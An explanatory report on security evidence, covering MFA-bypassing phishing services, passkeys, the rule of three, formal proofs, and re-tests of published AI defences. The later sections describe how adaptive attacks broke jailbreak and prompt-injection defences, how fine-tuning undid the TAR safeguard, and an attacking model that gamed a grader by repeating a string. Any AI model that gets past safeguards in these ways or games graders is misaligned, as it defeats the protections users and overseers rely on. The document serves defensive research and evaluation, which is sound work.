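Every check in this sequence succeeds, but it is wrong to assume that only the person who completed the login can use it. Aggarwal (2026), in *Tracking BigBear 2.0 Evilginx2 Phishing Campaign*, notes that Microsoft's session token is not tied to a particular device or location, so it works equally well for a thief. This is true whether the second factor was a text message, an app code or a prompt.

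In *Catching Transparent Phish* (2021), Kondracki and colleagues worked out how to recognise the toolkits behind these relays from how their network traffic behaves. They then examined suspicious web addresses from public sources for a year and found 1,220 phishing sites that used a relay. Public blocklists contained only 43.7% of the sites' domains, so software that relied on those lists would have missed more than half. The true number of sites must have been higher, since the researchers could only examine addresses that someone had already reported as suspicious.

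Criminals no longer need to run a toolkit themselves. Tycoon 2FA, a subscription service that appeared in August 2023, let customers get past MFA and steal session tokens. Cloudflare, a network security company, helped disrupt the service in March 2026. It reports that subscribers often used the stolen sessions for business email compromise, in which a criminal writes from or imitates a trusted mailbox to divert a payment (Cloudflare, 2026). The FBI recorded $3.05 billion in losses from such fraud in 2025, about 175 times the losses from SIM swaps. Much of this fraud requires only a convincing email address, not a hijacked account, so the total explains why people pay for services like Tycoon 2FA but does not measure the harm those services do.

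When one service is taken down, its customers can move to another. Okta, which sells login software, has tracked VoidProxy, a competitor of Tycoon 2FA, since at least January 2025. In June 2026, three months after the action against Tycoon 2FA, the security firm CloudSEK discovered BigBear 2.0 and gained administrator access to its control panel. According to Aggarwal's report for the firm, at least five groups of customers rented BigBear 2.0 to attack Microsoft 365 accounts. The service routed each victim's login through a home internet connection in the victim's country, so that the location would look plausible to Microsoft.

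The panel held 5,137 records linked to 461 organisations. They included 1,032 passwords, 4,148 session cookies (the usual form of session token) and 474 complete sign-ins in which the victim had passed MFA. IntelFusions' *Phishing service switches off security keys to beat MFA* (2026) calls each cookie "a working key to somebody's mailbox", but Aggarwal describes only the 474 sign-ins as fully compromised accounts. The number of cookies is therefore a poor measure of how many people lost control of their email.

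It-daily's *Over 5,000 stolen credentials* and eSecurity Planet's *BigBear 2.0 Bypasses Microsoft 365 MFA at 258 Organizations* (2026) both report that 461 organisations appear in the data, but only 258 had at least one complete sign-in. A company whose employees all ignored the email would probably have left no record in the panel, so the resulting 56% should not be read as the attack's success rate across organisations. The panel's own statistics are also unreliable. They put the conversion rate from passwords to complete sign-ins at over 100%, although 474 is only 46% of 1,032. Aggarwal attributes this to the relay sometimes capturing a session without anyone typing a password.

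### Whether passkeys can be phished

Passkeys and security keys remove the weakness that AiTM phishing exploits. When a user registers one with a website, the device creates a pair of cryptographic keys for that site's address. The private key stays with the user, and the site stores the public key. At each login, the site sends a random challenge, the browser supplies the address it is actually connected to, and the device signs the challenge with the key for that address. In an AiTM attack, the browser is connected to the attacker's address, for which the device has no key. The genuine site would also reject a signature made for any other address, so this protection doesn't depend on the user noticing the wrong address.

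In the summer of 2022, employees of Twilio and Cloudflare received similar text messages with links to counterfeit login pages. Some Twilio employees entered their details, and the attackers reached internal systems and customer data. At Cloudflare, at least 76 employees received the messages and three typed in their passwords, but every login there also required a security key, and the attackers could not get in.

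People at both companies fell for the same trick, so training doesn't explain why one attack failed. The obvious difference is the security key, though the companies surely differed in other ways and this was not a controlled experiment.

T-Mobile has a longer record with a larger workforce. According to EconoTimes, the company says that nearly all its staff now log in with phishing-resistant hardware keys and that phishing now compromises over 99% fewer employee credentials. In Fierce Network's *T-Mobile's cyber team*, the company describes going "hundreds and hundreds of days" between account compromises, a description that, unlike "unphishable", allows for some compromises.

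Address binding protects only the exchange between the device and the website, though, and most accounts have other ways in.

A fallback method is the simplest of these. BigBear 2.0 added code to the relayed login page that made the browser appear not to support security keys. The victim then had to choose another method, such as a texted code, and the relay captured the resulting session without involving the key's cryptography. IntelFusions therefore advises companies to remove the weaker methods rather than just add a stronger one. In 2019, Lee and colleagues had already found ten websites that recommended a secure method and suggested an insecure one as a backup. Removing backups creates a problem, however, because people who lose their keys or phones still need to reach their accounts.

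Attackers can also exploit account recovery. Someone who persuades a help desk to register a new key doesn't need the old one, and neither does an intruder who adds a login method from inside the account, as Cisco's attacker did. Cisco Talos reports that device compromise, one of the attacks on MFA that it tracks, rose by 178% in 2025, largely because callers tricked administrators into registering malicious devices. Talos gives no starting count, so the attack may still be rare. T-Mobile responded to the risk by requiring a selfie and government identification before it issues a key to an employee, so its security now depends partly on the identity check rather than on the login alone.

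Attackers have used the switch to passkeys as a pretext for phishing. The Hacker News' *Attackers Use Passkey Phishing to Hijack Microsoft Cloud Accounts and Exfiltrate Data* (2026) describes a campaign that Microsoft has detected since May 2026. The attackers call employees on their personal phones, claim to be from the company's IT help desk, and tell them they must update a passkey or lose access. A text message then leads the employee to a fake Microsoft page. Once inside the account, the attackers add their own login methods and download files and email in bulk.

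Some of these calls lead to device-code phishing, which gets around address binding without a fake login page. Device codes are meant for equipment such as televisions, on which typing a password is awkward. The television shows a short code, which the user enters on the service's real website from a phone or computer to authorise the device. In the attack, the attacker starts a device-code login, and the caller persuades the employee to enter the code. Because the employee is on the real site, a passkey works normally, and the employee's approval gives the attacker's device access to the account. An organisation with no equipment that needs device codes can block these logins.

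Session theft is the hardest problem to fix, because malware can copy the session token after a passkey login as easily as after any other. Changing the password doesn't necessarily end a stolen session, so the company has to revoke the session itself. Aggarwal notes that a thief who also obtains a refresh token, which a browser or app uses to renew its access, can typically keep using the account for 90 days or more. BigBear 2.0 renewed stolen sessions automatically.

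### How NIST and CISA changed their advice

US government guidance moved from recommending MFA in general to naming the methods that stop particular attacks, though it backtracked along the way. In 2016, a draft of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* called text-message codes deprecated, meaning that organisations should phase them out. A year later, as Lee and colleagues recount, NIST softened this to "restricted", its label for methods with known risks. The new label was arguably more accurate, because text codes have a weakness that users should know about but are still much safer than using a password alone.

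NIST's 2017 guidelines required resistance to impostor sites only at the highest of their three levels of assurance. The 2025 revision also requires services at the middle level to offer at least one phishing-resistant option. A service can comply and still let its users choose a weaker method, and BigBear 2.0 exploited that gap. Compliance therefore doesn't show how well any given account is protected.

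CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, made a similar change in October 2022, a few weeks after the Uber intrusion. It urged all organisations to adopt phishing-resistant MFA, which it called the gold standard, and recommended number matching as an interim measure for those that couldn't yet. In December 2024, after Chinese hackers broke into US phone networks, it advised people at high risk of targeting, such as senior officials, to stop using text-message codes. That advice is useful partly because it is meant for people facing a particular kind of attacker. Spies who can read messages inside the phone network don't need a SIM swap to get the codes, but few ordinary users have to worry about such spies.

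### What incident reports can and cannot establish

Cisco's account alone is enough to disprove the claim that "an attacker with only a password can't get in". Reports like it are also the best source on how an attack works, because they include details that a percentage from a login provider leaves out. The attacker in Cisco's case needed a saved password, a series of phone calls, one approval and the ability to register new devices, so the company could have stopped the intrusion at any of several points.

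We can't tell from incident reports how often these attacks happen, because nobody knows how many go unreported. The well-known cases came to light in unusual ways. Uber's attacker posted a message to the entire company, Cisco's attacker set off alarms by logging in to many systems, and CloudSEK got into the criminals' control panel. An intruder who quietly reads one mailbox for a week may never appear in any report.

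The same problem affects larger collections of cases. The FBI received 971 SIM swap complaints in 2025, which would represent about 1,900 swaps if half of all victims complained, or nearly 49,000 if one in 50 did. The small decline since 2023 could reflect a change in the share of victims who report. Cisco Talos found that attackers used phishing to get in for 40% of incidents in 2025, but this is a share of known incidents, so a company can't use it to work out its own chance of an incident or the chance that a phishing email will succeed.

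Only providers can measure how often attackers get past MFA, because they can compare compromised accounts with all accounts, but they depend on incident reports to know what to look for. BigBear 2.0 made its relayed logins appear to come from the victim's own country, and a provider that failed to detect one would have recorded an ordinary login with MFA.

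## What testing and proof can establish about security

An account with no recorded break-in may be secure, but someone may have broken in unnoticed or may break in later. Better records would reveal more of the unnoticed break-ins, but not future ones. Developers use tests and mathematical proofs to learn about failures before they happen. Both can support strong claims, but only within the conditions of the test or the assumptions of the proof.

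### Why security advice accumulates

Herley (2016) points out in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that people can observe a break-in but cannot observe that a system will stay secure. A break-in can therefore refute the claim that a security measure is enough, but no observation can refute the claim that the measure is necessary.

A single SIM swap refutes the claim that a texted code is enough to protect an account. The claim that an account needs a texted code to be secure can't be refuted, because that would require an account shown to be secure without one, and nobody can show that any account is secure. Herley says he used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. By his own argument, this doesn't refute the advice that passwords must be longer, since a thief could still guess his password.

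Security advice therefore grows and rarely shrinks, since a new attack is a reason to add a measure but no observation counts as a reason to drop one. Herley also describes how easily people treat a sufficient measure as a necessary one. For example, random passwords of more than 40 characters would stop guessing. Someone who claims they are necessary can't be contradicted, because the evidence that they work fits both that claim and the claim that they are sufficient.

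People who treat several sufficient security measures as necessary can end up demanding the impossible. Using a different password for every account is enough to stop a breach at one site from exposing the others. But a person with 100 accounts and a random 40-bit password for each would have to memorise 4,525 random bits, 4,000 for the passwords and about 525 to match them to accounts. Herley compares this to learning 1,362 digits of pi.

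Password rules show how long an error can last without feedback. Herley and van Oorschot trace the demand for capitals, digits and special characters to a 1978 paper, which assumed that such rules would push users towards random-looking passwords. The paper also recommended storing passwords only in scrambled form, which is good practice but made it hard to check what users were choosing. Hardly anyone checked for three decades, and when researchers did measure the effect, they found that the rules did not work as predicted.

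Like the claim that a measure is "necessary" for security, the weaker claim that it "improves security" is hard to refute. If people who use the measure suffer as many break-ins as people who don't, its supporters can reply that it is a backup, like lifeboats on a ship that hasn't sunk, and they may be right. They can also reply that the attack is rare. Herley estimates that if one user in a million falls victim each year, a study would probably have to follow millions of users for several years to detect any benefit.

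Such claims become testable when they include a deadline. A year without a successful guess would refute "someone will guess this password within a year", but nothing could refute the same claim without the deadline. A claim that a measure helps also needs a condition under which the benefit should appear. For example, "among accounts with leaked passwords, those with MFA will be taken over at least 90% less often over the next year than those without it" would be false if both groups were taken over at the same rate. Microsoft's study of leaked passwords came close to testing this. People must also be able to tell whether the condition holds. Herley warns against phrases such as "given a sufficiently motivated attacker", because a supporter of the claim can always answer that the attackers in the study weren't motivated enough.

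The security writer Bruce Schneier (2016), in *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*, called the argument "both true and not true". He agreed that it is easier to demand another airport check than to show that one is unnecessary, but pointed out that people can compare the cost-effectiveness of different measures. Herley agreed in the comments and said he wanted more such comparisons. The two seem to differ mainly over how much trouble the asymmetry causes.

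Spring, Moore and Pym (2017) object more fundamentally in *Practicing a Science of Security* that falsifiability is an outdated test of what counts as science and gives no guidance on the harder job of designing reliable observations. This is a fair criticism of many calls to make security "scientific", but Herley takes no position on what counts as science. His argument needs only the practical point that an error nobody can detect will persist. Herley and van Oorschot partly address the objection by asking for tests that have a serious chance of refuting a belief instead of merely confirming it. One of their examples is an experiment that undermined the case for forced password changes by finding that many new passwords were easy to guess from the old ones.

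### How much a clean test record shows

Once a claim includes a failure rate, a short calculation gives the amount of testing it needs. Suppose a system fails in a share p of trials. If the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

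The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed without a failure | Time at one trial a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | 3 weeks |
| 1 in a million | About 3 million | 6 years |
| 1 in a billion | About 3 billion | 5,700 years |

The true failure rate may be far below the bound. (A two-sided interval, which splits the 5% between both ends, gives an upper bound of about 3.7/n, or 0.4% for 1,000 clean trials.) A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 would take about 47,000 trials instead of 30,000.

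Some systems have targets at the bottom of this table. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a common target for civil aircraft of fewer than 10<sup>−9</sup> catastrophic failures per hour of operation. Even a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met this target would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has several critical systems.

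Littlewood and Strigini work out what someone with no prior knowledge of a program should conclude after it has run for t<sub>0</sub> hours without failing. Under their assumptions, the chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is

t<sub>0</sub> / (t<sub>0</sub> + t)

If a tester has no prior reason to trust a program, and it has run for some time without failing, the chance that it will run that long again without failing is one half. For even odds of a billion hours without failure, the tester would first have to run the program for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without seeing a failure. Running 1,000 copies at once would cut this to about 114 years. A tester who already has good reasons to trust the program needs less testing, but with a target this strict, nearly all the confidence has to come from those reasons.

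Fixing faults as testing finds them improves reliability less and less. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that testers find first tend to be the ones that cause frequent failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to be confident that it hasn't is to run another long test.

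Evidence from outside the test, such as a development method's track record, adds limited assurance. If a method has worked on all of n earlier projects, and we knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that it works on the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in a row, the chance of failure on the next project is still 1 in 12.

Redundancy has a similar weakness, which matters for AI safeguards because developers often stack several filters. Two filters that each miss one attack in 1,000 would together miss one in a million if their failures were independent. But as Littlewood and Strigini explain, an input that defeats one program is probably a difficult one, so a second program is more likely than usual to fail on it too. If both filters miss exactly the same attacks, the second adds nothing. In experiments with independently written versions of the same software, using several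 versions improved reliability by much less than independence would imply.

Many readers thought Littlewood and Strigini's earlier paper set a fixed limit on the reliability anyone can demonstrate, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they replied that they had never set one, since the limit depends on the system and on how much testing its developers can do. Faster computers had by then made long simulated tests feasible, so the doubt shifted to whether the test equipment and the program that checks each result were reliable. In a jailbreak test, that program is often another AI model. Reliability targets had also become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor was allowed to fail once in a billion demands, compared with once in 10 million for the Sizewell B reactor two decades earlier.

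### When attackers choose the tests

The 3/n rule applies only if the trials represent what the system will face in use, which is hard to ensure even without attackers. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to predict its reliability in one environment from tests in a different one. An attacker deliberately creates an environment that the tests didn't cover.

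Suppose a filter fails on one in a million random inputs. It has a 97% chance of passing a test of 30,000 such inputs, and testers could then correctly claim that it fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000. But an attacker who finds one failing input can reuse and share it, so the filter could then fail against every attack. Testing three million random inputs would give a more precise failure rate for random inputs, but it wouldn't measure how often attackers succeed. In FAR.AI's tests of Grok 4.5, jailbreaks that experts chose worked far more often than randomly assembled ones.

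Attackers can also try repeatedly, so it is better to treat each attacker, rather than each attempt, as one trial. If 30 skilled teams, each free to adapt to the defence, all fail to break it within a week, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 10% on the share of such teams that would succeed in that time. This is a much weaker claim than "1 in 10,000", but it covers attackers who persist and adapt. It still assumes that the teams work independently and resemble future attackers, who will have newer methods. Both assumptions matter, because researchers have repeatedly broken published AI defences by adapting their attacks to them.

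### The chance that the argument is wrong

Since no test can show a risk of one in a billion within a reasonable time, figures like this come from arguments, such as a calculation based on physical laws or on the failure rates of a system's parts. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is the probability of disaster if the argument is sound. The actual probability also has to include the possibility that it isn't. If X is the disaster and A means "the argument is sound", then

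P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so we give it only a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed we still think disaster unlikely, at one in 1,000. The total is

10<sup>−9</sup> × 0.999 + 10<sup>−3</sup> × 10<sup>−3</sup> ≈ 10<sup>−6</sup>

or about one in a million, a thousand times the reported risk. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. The same formula applies to a claim that something is impossible. Such a claim sets P(X|A) to zero, but P(X) can still be well above zero.

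One objection is that both one-in-1,000 figures are guesses, though Ord and colleagues try to support the first with data. One study, after adjusting for how closely different journals are scrutinised, estimated that 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted, and many flawed papers never are. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. Ord and colleagues also split soundness into three conditions: the background theory is adequate, the model built from it is adequate, and the calculations are correct. If each condition had a 99.9% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the chance of a flaw would be about 0.3%.

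None of this establishes the risk of disaster when the argument is flawed, and the paper uses one in 1,000 only as an illustration. Many flaws are harmless. For example, an arithmetic error in a calculation about an asteroid doesn't make the asteroid more likely to hit the Earth. The table shows how much the overall risk estimate depends on the guesses when the reported risk is one in a billion.

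| Chance of a flaw | Risk of disaster if flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 90 million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 million |

The objection is right about "one in a million", which nobody should quote as an estimate, but it doesn't justify "one in a billion". Anyone defending that number would have to show that the chance of a flaw multiplied by the risk if there is one is below about one in a billion, which is a much bolder guess. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares AI risk with the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, adds that rough and contested probabilities from experts are unavoidable when doing nothing is also a choice.

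Uncertainty could also mean that the true risk is lower than reported. Ord and colleagues reply that this is hardly possible when the reported figure is almost zero, because nearly any other value would be higher. They also argue that more analysis is still useful even though every argument might be flawed. If two independent arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is only one in a million. As with stacked filters, this holds only if the arguments don't share a mistaken assumption.

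Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, could create a dangerous black hole. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, speaking at a conference, mentioned probabilities below 10<sup>−40</sup>. Nobody can be that sure of a theory, or even of a calculation, so the figure can't be the total risk. The case for the collider's safety therefore rests on how reliable the physics is rather than on how small the figure is, though this doesn't mean the collider was dangerous.

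The correction matters much less for larger risks. If an argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, a reported risk of 10% could rise to at most 10.1%, even if disaster were certain whenever the argument was flawed. Most failure rates for MFA and AI safeguards are high enough that measurement problems matter more than the correction, but numeric targets in AI safety cases can be low enough that the correction matters more.

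### What a security proof covers

A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, which no test can. *Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects* (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018) defines a proof about a computer system as a sound, mechanised argument that a formal model of the system has certain properties. The model includes an attacker with specified powers. Researchers who say they have proved a system secure usually mean that it withstands every attack possible with those powers, but non-experts tend to take this to mean that it withstands every possible attack.

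The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps programs apart. Verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 200,000 lines of proof (Böhme, 2024, *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*). The proofs establish confidentiality, among other properties: a program cannot read data without permission.

In January 2018, a few years after the confidentiality proof, researchers disclosed an attack called Spectre. To save time, modern processors predict what a program will do next and start doing it. For example, when a program checks that a position lies inside a list before reading from it, the processor may read from that position before the check is complete. If the prediction was wrong, the processor discards the result, but the read has already changed the contents of the cache, a small, fast memory.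 An attacker can detect this change by timing later operations and use it to work out secret data. *Crisis*, from Australia's national research agency, CSIRO, describes Spectre and a related attack, Meltdown, as going one level below the operating system and so bypassing its checks.

Böhme writes that Spectre violated seL4's confidentiality guarantee. According to the project's *What the Proofs Assume*, the confidentiality proof covers only the ways of leaking information that its hardware model includes, and timing is not one of them. Both descriptions are right. The theorem is still true, but a customer who took it to mean that secrets never leak was mistaken. The seL4 team warns that formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean".

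The proofs also assume that the hardware works correctly, that about 340 lines of low-level code are right, that the roughly 1,200 lines that start the kernel leave it in a proper state, and that devices able to write directly to memory don't misbehave. Attackers can look for places where such assumptions are false. Böhme describes a study in which Bognar and colleagues examined two processor security designs with formal proofs, identified nine assumptions behind the proofs, and found a way to exploit every one.

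Proofs are still worth having because, in Herley and van Oorschot's words, a proof "concentrates doubt on the assumptions". A reviewer of seL4 can spend less time on thousands of lines of verified code and more on the hardware and the startup code. Similarly, a company that uses passkeys can concentrate on removing the weaker login methods.

However, few people read the assumptions. In February 2018, Murray and van Oorschot found more than 8,300 web pages that mentioned seL4 alongside terms such as "unhackable" or "bug free", although some of the writers may have been rejecting those terms. Checking what a theorem means also takes expertise. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to prepare two lectures on it.

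We also don't know how often proved properties turn out to be false in practice. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting this evidence, although methods of proof had improved. Without it, anyone who applies Ord and colleagues' formula to a proof has to guess the chance of a flaw.

Böhme suggests treating each successful attack as a counterexample that shows which property or assumption was missing, so researchers can add it to the model and prove the system secure again. Work on seL4 since Spectre has followed this pattern. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) describes the effort to prove that one program cannot signal to another through timing. The operating system must either give each program its own part of the processor's memory caches and similar components, or erase all traces of one program before switching to the next. It must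 also make every switch take the same time, because the length of a switch could itself carry information.

Common processors could not do all of this. In tests on Intel-compatible and Arm chips, many components had no command for erasing their contents. Some of these also couldn't be switched off, which left leaks that no operating system could close. Sison's group worked with ETH Zürich on an open processor design that adds the missing features. The proof was still in progress in 2026 and will apply only to hardware with those features.

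### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want proofs for AI systems as well. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue that powerful AI should provably satisfy requirements that humans have specified, and that no other approach can guarantee control over it. They reason that a highly capable system might find a weakness its testers missed, but it couldn't do something mathematically impossible, however intelligent it was. They expected AI to write most of the proofs. People wouldn't have to trust that AI, because a simple program can check a proof even when finding it was very difficult.

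In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues set out a general framework with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee may be a probability rather than a certainty.

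Suppose an AI system controls an electricity grid. The world model would describe how power lines and generators respond to changes in demand, and the specification might require that no line carries more than its rated load. The verifier could then prove that, for every pattern of demand the model covers, the chance of an overload within a year is below one in 10,000. If a storm brings down a line in a way the model doesn't cover, the guarantee no longer applies. In the terms of Ord and colleagues, the proof gives P(X|A), and an adequate world model is part of A.

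Critics doubt that anyone can write the specification for less technical tasks. A line's rated load is a number, but whether an answer about chemistry helps someone build a weapon depends on who reads it and what they already know. Böhme similarly asks how we would know that a formal definition of "fairness" in machine learning matches what people mean by the word.

Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its environment, not to the product in the real world, and this objection also applies to the world model. Engineers in other fields allow for errors in their models by adding a safety margin, such as by building a bridge to carry more than its expected load. Software often has no clear equivalent of load, so it is hard to know what a margin would be.

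Supporters of guaranteed safe AI reply that a world model doesn't have to be complete. It can be cautious and allow for many possible responses, as long as the proof covers all of them. Developers can also restrict the system to a narrow task, or verify a plan or program the AI has produced instead of the AI itself. While the system is running, a monitor can compare events with the model and switch control to a simpler backup if they diverge. These replies are convincing for a system like the electricity grid but much weaker for a general-purpose chatbot, because a cautious model of everything readers might do with its answers would rule out almost any answer.

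AI systems can now write long machine-checked proofs, so the main obstacle is deciding what to prove, even for the seL4 kernel. Sison reports that nobody had proved that seL4's system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel, behave as its reference manual describes. An earlier proof about a software library that runs on seL4 had assumed that they do. By 2026 Sison's group had nearly finished the proofs for a few of these calls. The group had a manual to start from, but nobody has a comparable description of everything a general-purpose language model should and shouldn't do.

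## Experiments that re-tested published AI defences

Developers test defences for general-purpose language models instead of proving them secure. They usually run the first tests themselves and report that few attacks succeed. Other researchers have since re-tested many of these defences with adaptive attacks, which they design using knowledge of each defence, and most of the attack success rates were no longer low.

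### Image classifiers, 2017 to 2020

Earlier published defences for image classifiers failed in the same way. They were meant to protect against slight changes to a picture that make a classifier mislabel it. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner got past ten methods for detecting such altered pictures. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues showed that some defences only hid the gradient, which attackers use to work out how to change each pixel. Attackers could still beat these defences by estimating the gradient another way. Tramèr and colleagues broke more defences in 2020.

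Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) recall in *The Attacker Moves Second* that variants of simple, known attacks broke many of these defences. One approach did give meaningful protection. Developers generated fresh attacks throughout training and taught the classifier to resist them, but this worked only against the kinds of attack used in training.

Defences for language models are harder to test than defences for image models. A short program could break an image defence better than any person. One well-known automatic attack on language models, however, needs about 256,000 queries to optimise 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), and skilled people often do better by trial and error. Many researchers therefore test their defences on fixed lists of old jailbreaks or with generic attacks run at low effort. Nasr and colleagues consider this worse than how image defences were tested a decade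 earlier.

### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations reported attacks on 12 recent defences. Some of the defences target jailbreaks, and others target prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page so that an AI agent reading it acts against its user. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

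The researchers used four kinds of attack. One followed the model's gradients, and another trained an attacking model by scoring its repeated attempts. A third had a language model rewrite its most promising attempts, with up to 800 queries per scenario. The fourth came from more than 500 people who entered an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. For each defence, the researchers picked the attacks they thought most likely to work.

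| How the defence works | Defences and success rate of the automated attack |
|---|---|
| Extra wording keeps the model to its task | Spotlighting 99%, Prompt Sandwiching 95%, RPO 98% |
| Training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers 100%, StruQ 100%, MetaSecAlign 96% |
| A separate filter looks for attacks | PromptGuard 94%, Protect AI 90%, Model Armor 90%, PIGuard 71% |
| A hidden check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know | Data Sentinel 100%, MELON 95% |

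The rates come from different models and test sets, so they can't be used to rank the defences. Comparing each defence's old and new results is more informative. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on a standard set of prompt injections, and the adaptive attack raised it to 96% in the same setting. MELON relied partly on secrecy, but the attack succeeded 76% of the time even before the researchers told the attacking model how the defence worked.

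The results for OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini show how little a fixed test can measure. The standard prompt injections never succeeded against the model, even with no defence, while the search attack succeeded in 75% of scenarios. A developer could have added a useless defence and truthfully reported that no attack in the standard test succeeded.

Some of the defences helped. Spotlighting cut the search attack's success rate against GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, although Nasr and colleagues write that defences based on extra wording, as it is, added no robustness. They expect that a larger attack budget would close such gaps, which is plausible, but they didn't test it. PIGuard reduced the attack's success rate against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 100% to 71%, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%, a loss few customers would accept.

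The team also left out defences that make an agent plan its actions before it reads any untrusted text. The attacks would have failed against these defences in most of the chosen scenarios, because text the agent reads later cannot change the plan. Like passkeys, these defences don't depend on anyone recognising an attack, but they suit only some tasks. The 12 failures therefore don't show that every possible defence fails.

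People did better than the automated search. At least one competitor succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%. But most single submissions failed. With MELON protecting one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4% of submissions succeeded, compared with 11.1% without it. The success rate per submission is a poor measure of a defence, just as the rate per login attempt is for MFA. With PromptGuard on another Gemini model, the rate rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. A filter is unlikely to help attackers that much, so the rise probably reflects who took part and how hard they tried.

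Nasr and colleagues write that the most a good evaluation can do is "*fail to prove that the defense is broken*". They advise developers to try to break their own defences by hand and to release code so that others can try. They say human testers should know how the defence works and developers should treat automated attacks as a minimum. They also recommend checking the automatic graders. In one of their own runs, the attacking model learned to earn a high score by repeating a string.

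### What happened to the claim about TAR

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download and run it. Those developers can't filter requests to the downloaded copies or suspend accounts, and a user can strip out the model's refusals by fine-tuning it (training it further on chosen text). *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, August 2024) presented a method called TAR that was meant to prevent this. The researchers wrote that adversaries could not remove its safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning", where each step is one update of the weights.

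TAR rehearses the attack during training. After scrambling how the model processes hazardous text, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes it for 64 steps, then adjusts the original weights to make that attack less useful. If θ stands for the weights, training minimises

λ<sub>TR</sub> · E[L<sub>TR</sub>(attack(θ))] + λ<sub>retain</sub> · L<sub>retain</sub>(θ)

The first term averages over the simulated attacks and is small when the attacked model still can't predict hazardous text with any confidence. The second term is small when the unattacked model keeps its ordinary abilities. The two λ values balance these aims. The formula doesn't cover attacks that differ greatly from the simulated ones.

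The developers tested the models with a multiple-choice quiz on knowledge related to biological weapons, on which guessing scores 25%. The undefended model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, scored 70.5%. After up to 28 different fine-tuning attacks, the TAR model averaged 31.3%, while models with other defences averaged 57% to 60%.

Four months later, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-tested the released models in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and found that small changes were enough to undo the defence.

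| Change to the test | Result on the quiz |
|---|---|
| Repeat three of the original attacks five times each, with different random seeds | The best run of each attack scored over 60%; the original paper had reported about 45% for one attack and complete failure for the other two |
| Begin fine-tuning with smaller updates | The attack recovered most of the lost score consistently |
| Fine-tune only on text the model was supposed to remember | The score largely recovered |
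| Ask the questions in the model's usual chat format, without any fine-tuning | The first released version scored over 45% instead of about 25% |

TAR seems to have worked largely by making the first few updates so large that they damaged the model, which is why smaller updates bypassed it. The hazardous knowledge returned after training on permitted text, which suggests that TAR had hidden it rather than removed it.

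Tamirisa and colleagues found an error in their training data and released a second version, which no longer gave better answers in chat format. But it often produced nonsense when asked harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?", and it scored 4.8% on a maths test, compared with 74.4% for the undefended model.

The original paper had already reported that LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs little compute because it trains only a small add-on to the model, largely defeated TAR. Only two of the 28 attacks used LoRA, so averaging the results hid this weakness. If 26 attacks left the score at 25% and two raised it to 70%, the average would be about 28%, which looks like a strong defence even though an attacker would use one of the two that work.

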